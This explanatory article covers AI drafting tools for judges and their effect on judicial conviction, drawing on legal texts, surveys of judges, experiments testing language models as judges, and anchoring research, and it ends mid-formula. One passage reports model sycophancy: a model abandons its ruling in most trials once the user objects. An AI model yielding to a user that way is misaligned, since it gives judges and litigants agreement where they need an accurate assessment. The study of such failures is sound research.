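# AI drafting tools for judges and their effect on judicial conviction

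## How judges form a conviction and where an AI draft enters their work

AI drafting tools for judges are computer systems that write all or part of a court decision for a judge to review. Most current tools use a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and produces text in answer to a request. They are a type of decision-support tool, which gives an official a score, a recommendation, a summary or a draft but leaves the final decision to the official. Courts use drafting tools mainly because they have more cases than they can handle. Radu (2026), in *Best practices in promoting the use of AI applications*, counts 176 AI applications in the Council of Europe's public database on justice systems, 146 of them in its member states, but the total also includes transcription, anonymisation and chatbots for the public.

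Judicial conviction is the judge's own settled view of what happened and what the law requires, formed from the evidence and argument in the case. A draft decision is a text proposing the facts, reasons or outcome of a judgment, which the judge may adopt, edit or reject. Many legal systems require the judge to hold a view as well as issue a correct document, so even an accurate, well-written draft can leave a legal problem. The dispute over AI drafting tools is whether a judge who works from a machine's draft still forms their own view or adopts the one in the draft.

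### Conviction in the legal texts

The best-known formula comes from the French assize court, which tries the most serious crimes. Before the court retires to deliberate, the presiding judge must read an instruction aloud. French Business Law's *Article 353* gives the text as it stood before a law of 23 July 2026 amended the code of criminal procedure (Lefebvre Dalloz, *Supplément au Code de procédure pénale 2027*, 2026). Judges and jurors need not account for how they convinced themselves, subject to the court's duty to give reasons for its decision. They must examine, in silence, what impression the evidence and the defence have made on their reason, and then answer a single question: "Do you have a deep conviction?" (*intime conviction*). In *La preuve aux assises* (2005), Blanc, writing as president of an assize court in Paris, called the instruction somewhat solemn.

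A second provision applies the idea beyond the assize court. According to French Business Law's *Article 427 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure*, the prosecution may prove an offence by any method, and the judge decides on personal conviction, but only on evidence that was raised in the proceedings and that both sides could dispute. This limit matters for AI drafting because a "fact" that appears only in the draft has never been put before the parties.

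French revolutionaries adopted the formula in 1791 in reaction to an older system of fixed rules of proof. Some of those rules allowed a guilty verdict only with two witnesses, others only with a confession, so a judge might have to decide against his own belief. In *«Intime conviction» in Germany*, Ambos (2023) recounts how the jurist Savigny opposed such rules in Prussia in the 1840s, arguing that a person comes to believe a fact through a mixture of experience, logic and the circumstances of the case that no general rule can capture. Ambos also explains that *intime conviction* is a method of weighing evidence, though it is often mistaken for a standard of proof, and that it leaves open how sure the judge must be. On his account, a conviction must rest on reasons that the judge could communicate to others, so a hunch is not enough.

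Under section 286 of the German civil procedure code, quoted in Cross Channel Lawyers' *Standard of Proof in German Civil Litigation*, the court decides "at its discretion and conviction" whether a factual allegation is true, taking account of the whole hearing and all the evidence, and must state the reasons for its conviction. According to the European Judicial Network's *Taking of evidence*, the court needs a certainty that silences doubt in practice, which is more than a high probability but does not require excluding all doubt. Witnesses normally have to testify before the trial court itself, because that court has to assess them.

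Common-law countries have no text quite like these for professional judges. The nearest idea is the duty of independent judgment, which requires that whoever signs a decision has made it. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups in 2025 with 12 British judges, five of them justices of the UK Supreme Court. One participant said that judges are personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name, so they have to check it. This is how some senior judges describe their job, but it is not a ruling on what the duty requires.

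The French and German provisions concern facts. Judges have less freedom on questions of law, because statutes and precedents bind them and a higher court can substitute its own reading. A judge can hold a conviction about either, but errors about facts are harder to find. Anyone with a database can discover that a cited case does not exist, while almost no one who was not in the courtroom will notice a slanted account of which witness was believable. The British judges made a similar distinction. A county court judge was firm that fact-finding should stay with humans, while another judge found setting out already settled facts on appeal "extremely tedious" and was open to handing that work to AI.

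Conviction also differs from the statement of reasons, the part of a judgment that explains the decision to the parties and to higher courts. French assize courts once gave verdicts without reasons, while ordinary criminal judges had to provide them, a difference raised in a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale. Jurors in those courts formed a conviction without a statement of reasons. A language model can write several pages of orderly reasons even when nobody holds the view they express.

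### One case from file to signature

Suppose a buyer sues a garage, claiming it hid accident damage to a used car it sold. The file contains the contract, some messages, an expert report and two witness statements. The judge reads the file, looks up the law, holds a hearing, decides, writes the judgment, revises it and signs. An AI tool can be used at nearly every step.

An AI tool can summarise the file. Wu interviewed Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, and other early adopters for *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*. Rodriguez loads the court filings into a tool that produces a timeline at once. His law clerks, the young lawyers who assist him, would need between half an hour and an hour. For an imagined age discrimination case, he described uploading all the evidence and asking for any statements that appear discriminatory. In the car case,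 a judge could ask for every message about damage. This saves a good deal of reading, but the tool selects the messages and may leave out one in which the seller wrote only that the car had "had a bit of history".

An AI tool can do legal research. Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, asks hers for the controlling California authorities on a subject, then asks it narrower questions. A tool can also help prepare for a hearing. Rodriguez sometimes uses one to suggest questions for the lawyers or identify weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument, which is already close to the merits.

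AI can propose an outcome, write some or all of the reasons, and polish the final text. One of the British judges was certain that AI could save 10 percent of his or her time by briefly summarizing the paperwork and suggesting an answer. Another participant complained that three quarters of an English judgment consists of facts, statute and the parties' arguments, and wanted AI to write all of that and leave the judge to add the decision.

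The order in which the judge decides and the tool drafts matters most for conviction. In decision-first use, the judge decides the outcome and main grounds, and the tool then writes or edits the text. The judge in the car case might conclude that the buyer wins because the garage's mechanic was not believable, and instruct the tool to work on that basis. In draft-first use, the tool proposes an outcome or reasons before the judge has reached a view. It might suggest dismissing the claim because the contract excludes liability, and the judge would start from that suggestion.

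Jessner, Rodriguez and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, all told Wu that they decide first and have the tool draft afterwards. These accounts are self-reported. Even a judge who decides before the tool starts drafting may already have read its analysis of the dispute, for example after asking it for the weak points of the plaintiff's case.

### Writing as a test, and the reply from law clerks

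Decision-first use protects the forming of a conviction but can still remove a check on it, because writing the reasons can lead a judge to undo the decision. Our judge leaves the hearing sure that the garage lied, then finds while writing that the only evidence of concealment is a message sent a week after the sale. The judge must now find other support in the file or change the result. A judge who gives the same outcome to a language model may get back a fluent paragraph that doesn't mention the gap.

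One British judge said that thinking through the result is part of writing "the clever bit" of a judgment, and doubted that a system working by prediction does the same thing. Another feared that judges would stop going to the source documents, where a person browsing can notice something that does not fit. Supreme Court justices said that they write their judgments themselves. An assistant may supply research or a chronology, but the judge then goes back to the cases and documents. All this testimony describes how judges work, without a count of how often a result changed during writing, and it comes largely from courts that have the time to work this way. Solovey and colleagues think that drafting support may make more sense in courts of first instance, which have far more cases and perhaps less time for writing, though these courts also find the facts.

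The strongest reply is that judges have long signed drafts by clerks, above all in the United States, and few lawyers regard the resulting judgments as anyone's but the judge's. If a judge can adopt the reasons in a clerk's draft by reading and correcting it, the same should hold for a machine's draft. Patterson likened an AI draft to a starting text that the judge then fills out with facts and case law, and some judges have no team of clerks. The reply shows that judges never had to write every sentence themselves to decide a case, but clerks' drafts may still influence their decisions. One federal judge admitted to worrying, even with human staff, about glossing over a nuance that the judge would have caught working alone, and expected AI to multiply the risk.

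Another obvious difference between a clerk and an AI tool is scale. A clerk's misunderstanding of limitation periods affects the cases of one judge, or a few. Learned Hand, a start-up that builds an AI tool for judges, told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its product, and the legal publishers Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have contracts to supply AI tools to the federal judiciary. An error in a widely used model could recur in many courts at once, and an appeal court using the same product might miss it for the same reason. Appeals rely on different people looking at the case. The British judges noted that panels grow as a case rises, and one presumed that there would be no point in adding judges if AI were used.

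The judge can also ask a clerk why the draft rejects the mechanic's account and which document supports that. The clerk has read the file, may have attended the hearing, and can admit to being unsure. A language model will answer such questions too, but its answer is newly generated text, not a reliable record of how it produced the draft, so the judge has to check both the draft and the answer against the file.

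AI drafts often reach judges through their clerks. In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued documents with citations to nonexistent cases and made-up quotations. These were hallucinations, which are false statements or sources that a language model presents as real. Lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors, and the judges traced them to a clerk and an intern who had used AI.

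### What would count as distortion

Three terms describe how a draft might distort a decision. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output, or to miss what it failed to flag, because one relies on the machine instead of checking for oneself. The judge who never sees the message about the car's "history" because the tool did not list it shows the second form. Anchoring is the pull of a first number or proposal on a later judgment, even when it carries no information. Experiments have tested this effect extensively with numbers. If a draft opens with damages of 9,000 euros, the judge may settle on a figure closer to 9,000 than they otherwise would have, while believing that the draft's figure played no part. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation on a point that one would have decided correctly alone.

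Not every influence an AI tool has on a judge is improper. One British judge valued the prospect of a tool flagging that a provision was no longer in force, and a judge who then reads the repeal has confirmed the point in the law itself. Another observed that people searching through documents already half know what they hope to find, whereas the AI "doesn't know what you think the answer is". A tool might therefore correct a judge's existing bias as well as introduce a new one.

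Distortion here means an outcome or grounds that the judge would not have reached from the file alone. Grounds count even where the winner would have been the same, because the losing party appeals against them and later courts may follow them. A judge decides a case once, so nobody can tell from a single judgment what the same judge would have written without the draft. Detecting distortion therefore requires comparing judges who use the tool with judges who don't. A participant in the British focus groups proposed assigning AI assistance to half the judges at random and counting how often each group's decisions went to appeal. Others objected that it might take 500 years to generate enough data.

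### How common the tools are among US federal judges

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey run from Northwestern University, gives the best figures on judges' use of AI. In December 2025, the researchers wrote to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 federal judges, and 112 replied. Of those, 61.6 percent had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. Another 19.6 percent used one monthly, and 19.6 percent rarely.

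Yet when asked next what they used AI for, 56 judges (51 percent) chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of them had reported using a listed tool, seven rarely, five monthly and three weekly. The other 41 are close in number to the 43 who had ticked "never" for every tool. Jaitley and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to oversight, infrequent use or both. They also left "AI" undefined. The most used product on the list was the AI-assisted research built into Westlaw, a legal database, and some judges may think of it simply as Westlaw.

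Thirty percent of judges used AI for legal research, but only 1.8 percent (two out of 110) used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Another 2.7 percent used it to edit them. Five judges said that AI informed their decisions, and two said that they used it to make decisions. The survey provides no further detail about that last use.

These figures have a margin of error of up to nine points in either direction, and they could be further off if the 390 judges who did not reply differ from those who did. Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, at 39.8 percent for legal research, and several admitted that they did not know what their staff did with it. About a quarter had no official policy on AI in their chambers, while a fifth formally prohibited it. The survey left out state courts, which hear most American cases and where Jessner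 and Patterson are testing drafting tools.

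## Language models tested as judges and the limits of law as calculation

If the law and the facts determined a single answer in every case, a judge could check an AI draft the way one checks a sum. Judicial conviction would matter little, because anyone who followed the same steps would reach the same answer.

The idea of judging as calculation is old. Leibniz, who trained as a lawyer, hoped in the 1680s for a symbolic language in which two people who disagreed could calculate who was right. In 1764 the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria wanted criminal judges to reason by syllogism, deducing acquittal or punishment from the general law and the defendant's conduct. In the nineteenth century, according to Psyche's *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom*, many people assumed that well-trained judges with the same facts and laws would always reach the same verdict. The sociologist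 Max Weber, writing in the 1910s, described the modern judge of this theory as an automaton that takes in the documents and the fee at the top and delivers the judgment, with its reasons, at the bottom. Weber noted that lawyers angrily rejected this picture, but he suspected that a fully bureaucratic system of justice would come close to it.

This way of judging, called formalism, applies rules and precedents strictly, without regard to sympathy or the result.

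### Where the premises come from

Suppose the buyer who says the garage hid accident damage signed a contract that excludes liability. Under section 444 of the German Civil Code, a seller who fraudulently concealed a defect cannot rely on such an exclusion. The judge's work lies in establishing whether the garage fraudulently concealed a defect, because if it did, it plainly cannot rely on the exclusion.

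Some of that work is deciding whether a word fits the facts. A judge may have to decide whether an old dent that a previous owner had properly repaired is a "defect", or whether the garage "concealed" the accident if it wrote that the car had "had a bit of history". Such questions arise from what H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), called the open texture of rules. General words have a core of plain cases and a fringe where competent speakers disagree, because lawmakers cannot foresee everything. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. At the fringe, the judge has to choose whether the word applies before deducing a result.

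Judges have begun to ask language models this sort of question. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026) describes how a US federal appeals judge asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, though the point did not decide the case. The experiments in *Not ready for the bench* (2025) give little support to the practice. Changing a question's format could produce a very different reading from a model, and the models' readings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

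The judge must also choose the facts. The file on the car contains hundreds, and the deduction uses two or three. A judge selects facts with a rule in mind while using the facts to look for a rule. The German jurist Karl Engisch described the judge's gaze as wandering back and forth between the two. If the garage's silence matters most, the case is about concealment. If the buyer brought a friend who inspected the car and spotted the repair, the case may be about what the buyer already knew.

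Rules can also conflict with principles. In 1967, Ronald Dworkin gave the example of an 1889 New York case in which a grandson had poisoned his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. Read literally, the statute on wills gave it to him, but the court refused on the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that a rule either applies or does not, whereas a judge must weigh a principle against other considerations, using weights that the law does not specify.

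The mechanic may also testify that he knew nothing about an accident. Since courts gave up fixed rules of proof, they have had no formula for deciding whether to believe him.

A formalist can grant all of this and answer that most cases are nowhere near the fringe, because the words are plain, the parties agree on the facts, and no principle conflicts with the rule. For such cases, on this view, it would be enough to know that a language model reliably applies the rule. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and that this makes an AI judge undesirable in principle. Someone who cares only about correct results may not be troubled by that objection, but they still need to know what results the models give.

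### GPT-4o and the war-crimes appeal

The best-known test uses materials from an experiment on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. The case was real and came from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but the briefs were fictitious and focused on one easily understandable issue of law. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically. Each judge saw only one of the four resulting versions.

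The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, and law professors surveyed predicted that the precedent would have the larger effect. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

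Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Like the students, it was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. They then tried to make it decide more like the judges. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, their summary of the work, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of the paper reports "little success" in changing its decisions, and the October revision reports no success.

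The summary, which the language model Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, attributes the formalism to GPT-4o's architecture. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it cannot show whether the formalism comes from the architecture, the training texts or later tuning. The size of the sympathy effect among the judges is also uncertain, because the 31 judges were split among four versions, with about eight in each. Posner and Saran write that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, and a judge who declines to follow a weak precedent has not clearly made a mistake.

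### A fixed rule and a loose standard

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a second experiment on judges, which compares rules with standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance, as a speed limit does, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves the judge to weigh the circumstances. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car-accident case, in which they had to determine which state's law applied. The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the case papers made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. Depending on the court, the judge had to apply either a rule (the law of the place of the accident) or a standard (the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute).

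The judges' decisions provided at best weak evidence that the law influenced them, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a 2023 summary for conflict-of-laws specialists, Spamann and Klerman add that judges who should have applied the standard tended to decide as if the place-of-accident rule governed.

Some language models also departed from the law, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in the second half of 2025, made no errors under either the rule or the standard. In an April 2026 lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner contrasted this consistency with the performance of the judges, who were inconsistent and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledge that under a standard, a judge may be using the discretion it allows.

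The models' perfect score covers only one technical question, and the published experiment may have been in their training data. The sympathy effect found among human judges in the war-crimes appeal did not reappear in an experiment with about twice as many judges and a duller case. It is therefore too simple to conclude from the two experiments that judges follow their sympathies while machines follow the law.

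### Whether formalism is a fault

Posner and Saran argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome, and that GPT-4o's resemblance to law students counts against it. They do not conclude that the model is the better judge. In the lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, quotes the paper's passage about students in a 2025 column and says it made her and her co-author laugh.

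This argument assumes that experience taught the judges something that the students had yet to learn. That may be true of judging in general, but the war-crimes appeal illustrates it poorly. The judges were deciding a point of law, and a more likeable defendant changed the outcome, but their reasons did not mention this. A losing party cannot appeal against a ground that the judgment does not state. People whom judges tend to dislike have good reason to prefer someone who follows precedent.

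Consistency is another point in the models' favour. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and found that the models' sentences varied less. This is an improvement for defendants only if the sentences the models converge on are fair, because a consistent system applies the same mistake to everyone.

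Irrelevant facts do influence models in some settings. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models from 2025 an invented employment discrimination case and changed only the prestige of the company. Average awards against the prestigious company were roughly one and a half to three times as high. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave awards ranging from 20 million to 325 million dollars. The study is small, with ten valid answers per version, and Liu's comparison figure for humans is also a factor of three. Still, the findings are consistent with the other results. GPT-4o had a precedent to follow in the war-crimes appeal, but the discrimination case required a sum of money for which the law has no formula, and the models' awards varied with a detail that should have been irrelevant.

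### When the better advocate wins

The two cases Posner and Saran used each turned on a single issue with an answer that one could look up, at least on paper. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) deliberately chose questions without such an answer, drawn from 15 real appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five appeals each came from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total, covering both sides of every case. Other models acted as judges, in 20 set-ups. Each judge model received the facts, the central legal issue and one argument for each side, always from different advocates, and had to name the winner. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 such trials.

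They assigned the advocates to the two sides at random. If a judge model looked only at the merits of the case, each advocate would therefore win about half of its trials. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that even split:

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of trials each advocate won, and *n* is the total number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, *p* is 0.25. A *p* of 0 means the advocate's identity made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

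Every judge model was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time. (Suttle and Lillis write 71, but their highest score, 0.2008, corresponds to 70.) The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge model.

They also reversed the order in which the parties and their arguments appeared, leaving everything else alone. The winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials. In a separate test, they first let each model decide without any arguments and then showed it an argument for the opposite side only. Four of the set-ups give an idea of the spread:

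| Judge model in Suttle and Lillis | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Winner changed when order was reversed | Winner changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The second and third columns suggest that GPT-5 nano, a small model, could not tell a strong argument from a weak one and was deciding partly at random, although the first column alone makes it look the hardest to persuade. The large commercial models did much better, since an argument for one side alone seldom changed their decisions. All of these models were current in late 2025.

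The advocates' influence is not in itself evidence against a model, since parties argue their cases to influence the decision. A better advocate may find a precedent that the other missed, which gives the judge a new premise. Suttle and Lillis found some sign of this in eight head-to-head tests, where an advocate model that had seen the arguments from the real case beat the same model without them every time, though by small margins. But the order of the parties adds no premise, so if a model calculated the result from the law and the facts, swapping the two sides would not change the result. Even the most consistent model in the study changed its winner in about one trial in nine when the sides were swapped.

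In *Judge Dread?* (2026), an account for Irish lawyers, Suttle says that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable than models, because finding out would mean experimenting on them. The study's cases were also deliberately hard, and a model's answers would probably be steadier where the law is clear. That would make the study consistent with Posner and Saran's, since a model may apply a clear rule without fail and still be swayed by how a case is presented when competent judges disagree.

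In draft-first use, a judge who has a tool read both briefs and propose an outcome receives one draft, with one winner and orderly reasons. The judge cannot tell from the text whether the other party would have won had its brief come first, or whether the skill of one side's lawyers affected the outcome. The UK government plans AI assistants for "research and case analysis" in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle comments that such a model may make no decisions but still shapes the decisions people make.

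Asking the tool to reconsider is also an unreliable check, because it may abandon a correct draft when the judge objects. In another test, the models were given their own earlier ruling followed by an argument against it, as happens when a judge pushes back in a chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 55 percent of these trials, compared with 11 percent when it was given the same kind of argument without its earlier ruling. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user.

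### A bench memo about the wrong question

In the examples so far, someone had already settled what the models should decide. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment* (2026), Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, describes a case where settling that was the difficulty. The case was an application for review of a lower court's ruling. He used a legal AI tool connected to real case law to prepare a bench memo, which sets out the issues and arguments for a judge before the decision. He instructed the tool to work in stages. It had to verify the authorities that the parties cited, do its own research, summarise the pleadings and the record, and build a timeline before writing a neutral memo that did not recommend a result.

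The memo was careful and well organised, with no obvious hallucinations, and Schlegel thought it looked much like the work of a serious research attorney. Then his law clerk said, "Judge, I think this matter is moot," and the clerk was right. A case is moot when a ruling can no longer make any practical difference to the parties, and courts generally will not decide it.

A deduction starts from a question, which determines which rules and facts are relevant. If the garage had refunded the full price a week before the hearing and the buyer wanted nothing more, the court would have no reason to decide whether there was fraudulent concealment. A memo on that issue could still cite the right provision, weigh the messages fairly and reach a sound conclusion. Rechecking each step would not reveal the problem, because every step would be correct. Someone would have to check separately whether the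 court needed to decide the issue at all.

Schlegel himself raises the objection that the fault lies in the prompt. He says he may add a stage that checks for mootness, the parties' right to sue and the court's jurisdiction. But he answers that the clerk noticed the problem without such an instruction because she is an experienced lawyer who was thinking about the case as a whole.

I would be surprised if a checklist did not catch most moot cases, and lawyers use checklists for the same reason.

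A checklist, however, covers only the questions its author thought of, and the next case may depend on a different one. Schlegel also describes only a single episode and does not report how often clerks overlook mootness. A tired clerk with forty files might well have missed it too. The instruction not to recommend a result may have kept the tool from raising mootness, since calling a case moot comes close to proposing how to dispose of it.

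### The parts that are calculation

Some legal work is calculation. Once the judge has fixed the sum, the rate and the dates, working out interest is arithmetic. For example, interest on 9,000 euros at 8 percent for 90 days is 9,000 × 0.08 × 90/365, or 177.53 euros. Similar tasks include counting the days of a time limit under the rules for weekends and holidays, reading a court fee from a table, and checking an application against a fixed list of statutory requirements. An ordinary computer program does these jobs better than a language model because it gives the same output every time and anyone can inspect the formula.

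Even here, a judge may have to decide a fact before doing the calculation. Interest runs from the day the debtor fell into default, which the parties may dispute. A time limit may start when the buyer discovered the damage, and that date can depend on whether the judge believes the buyer.

The European Union's rules on flight delays require both calculation and legal judgment. As adopted in 2004, Regulation 261 sets compensation at 250, 400 or 600 euros, mainly by distance, so a program can work out the amount from the two airports. But the airline owes no compensation if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the disruption, and courts have spent years deciding whether strikes, bird strikes and technical faults qualify.

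## Experiments on how a proposed number or text moves a decision

The flight-delay rules set compensation in a table, but judges usually have to choose an award or a sentence from a range. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, reports that experienced judges who read the same file on a shoplifter chose anything from an acquittal to fifteen months in prison. A range that wide leaves room for judges to anchor on the figure in a draft decision.

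### Sentencing demands from dice

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether German legal professionals would follow a number they knew to be meaningless. Participants read a case file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and set a sentence as if they were the judge.

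The researchers told one group, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience, that the prosecutor's demand was a random number. Those who saw nine months still gave higher sentences than those who saw three. Because some of them might not have believed this instruction, the researchers had another group throw dice, loaded to come up as three or nine, and write the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The higher number again led to higher sentences, even though 79 percent of this group called the demand irrelevant to their decision.

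Daniel Kahneman made the dice experiment famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where he gives the average sentences as eight months and five months. He describes the participants as German judges with more than fifteen years on the bench, but according to Englich, the people who threw the dice were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience. The judges and prosecutors only read that the number was random.

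In a more realistic experiment, based on a rape case, a first-year computer science student played the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that sentences were almost eight months longer when the student demanded 34 months than when the student demanded 12. Englich found no sign in this series of experiments that experience protects judges from the effect. Experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and differed only in feeling more certain about their sentences.

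### A meritless motion before US magistrate judges

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for several biases in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). Magistrate judges handle much of the pretrial work in federal courts and try some civil cases. The anchoring question asked the judges how much they would award a man who lost the use of his legs when a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him.

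Half the questionnaires added a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argued that the claim was worth less than 75,000 dollars, the minimum for bringing this kind of case in federal court. The argument was hopeless because the injuries were so serious. Yet the judges who ruled on the motion first awarded about 880,000 dollars on average, compared with about 1.25 million among judges who did not see it. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* reports a reduction of 29 percent.

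This experiment suggests that a judge can reject a bad draft and still be influenced by a number in it. The same three researchers later showed judges figures in evidence that the law required them to ignore, and those figures also influenced the awards.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. About a quarter were legal professionals, a category that included 244 law students, and the rest were laypeople.

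Cohen's *d* measures the size of an effect as the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. Compared with seeing no anchor, seeing one had an effect of *d* = 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73). If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means the average person who saw a high anchor would give a higher figure than about 72 percent of those who saw none. The effect was larger between a high anchor and a low one (*d* = 0.91) because the two pull answers in opposite directions.

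The experiments on legal professionals fall around these averages. The magistrate judges' question had 116 usable answers and an effect of 0.42. The sentencing experiment that announced a random demand had 39 participants and an effect of 0.71, and the dice experiment had 52 and an effect of 0.80. With so few people, the estimates are rough. Results also vary a good deal between experiments on similar people. The meta-analysis lists effects from 0.03 to 1.75 for experiments in a single paper on international arbitrators.

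Bystranowski and colleagues found some evidence of publication bias (studies with weak or no effects may have stayed unpublished), so the true averages are probably somewhat smaller. They are unlikely to be zero, because *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from many fields, reports a large effect even after correcting for extensive publication bias. It also suggests that numbers people just happen to see have little or no effect. A docket number at the top of a draft should therefore do no harm, but the proposed award is different because the judge has to consider whether it is right.

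Bystranowski and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Palo Alto University, conclude that a counter-anchor, such as a defendant's lower offer, works to some extent but does not substantially weaken the main anchor. Englich reports that even defence lawyers shift towards the prosecutor's demand when they recommend a sentence, apparently without noticing. If a court asked the parties to comment on an AI draft, their objections might also start from the draft's figure.

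### Whether the anchor changes the judge's view

Anchoring could affect judicial conviction in two ways, depending on how it works. According to the selective accessibility model, a person who considers whether a nine-month sentence is right searches memory for reasons why it might be, and those reasons then come to mind more easily when the person decides. In the shoplifting case, the judge would think more about the eleven earlier thefts and less about the value of the goods. This would change the judge's view of the case, and the sentence would follow from that view.

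According to the scale distortion theory, the person's view stays the same and only its translation into a number changes. The judge still considers the theft moderately serious but, after seeing nine months, no longer sees six as a moderate sentence. Bystranowski and colleagues think that the evidence does not favour either account and that each may explain part of the effect.

A 1996 experiment with students by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein supports both. Higher demands by the plaintiff led to higher awards without making the injury seem more severe, as scale distortion would predict. But according to Englich's review, higher demands also changed what participants believed about the facts, making them think it more likely that the defendant had caused the injury. If a draft had the same effect on a judge, an inflated figure for damages could affect the finding of liability as well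 as the award.

### The weight a judge gives to a draft

Psychologists have a simple measure of how far someone follows a proposal, called the weight of advice:

*w* = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a judge is inclined to impose 24 months, sees a draft that proposes 36, and settles on 30. The judge has moved 6 of the 12 months towards the draft, so *w* = 6/12 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the judge kept the original figure, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted the draft's. The formula cannot be used when the draft matches the judge's first figure, because the denominator is zero. It also does not work for a draft that only proposes which party should win, so a researcher would instead count how often judges switch sides.

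Englich and her colleagues did not ask for a first figure, but random assignment allows a rough estimate of the demand's weight, because without the demands the two groups would have chosen about the same sentences on average. If everyone gives the demand the same weight, that weight equals the gap between the groups' final sentences divided by the gap between the two demands. For the computer science student's demands of 34 and 12 months, this gives about 8/22, or 0.36, which means the sentences moved more than a third of the way toward a layman's number.

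Some weight is rational when the advice carries information. Suppose there is a correct figure, and the judge's estimate and the draft's both scatter around it, with independent errors. The weight that makes the combined estimate most accurate is

*w*\* = *σ*ⱼ² / (*σ*ⱼ² + *σ*ₐ²)

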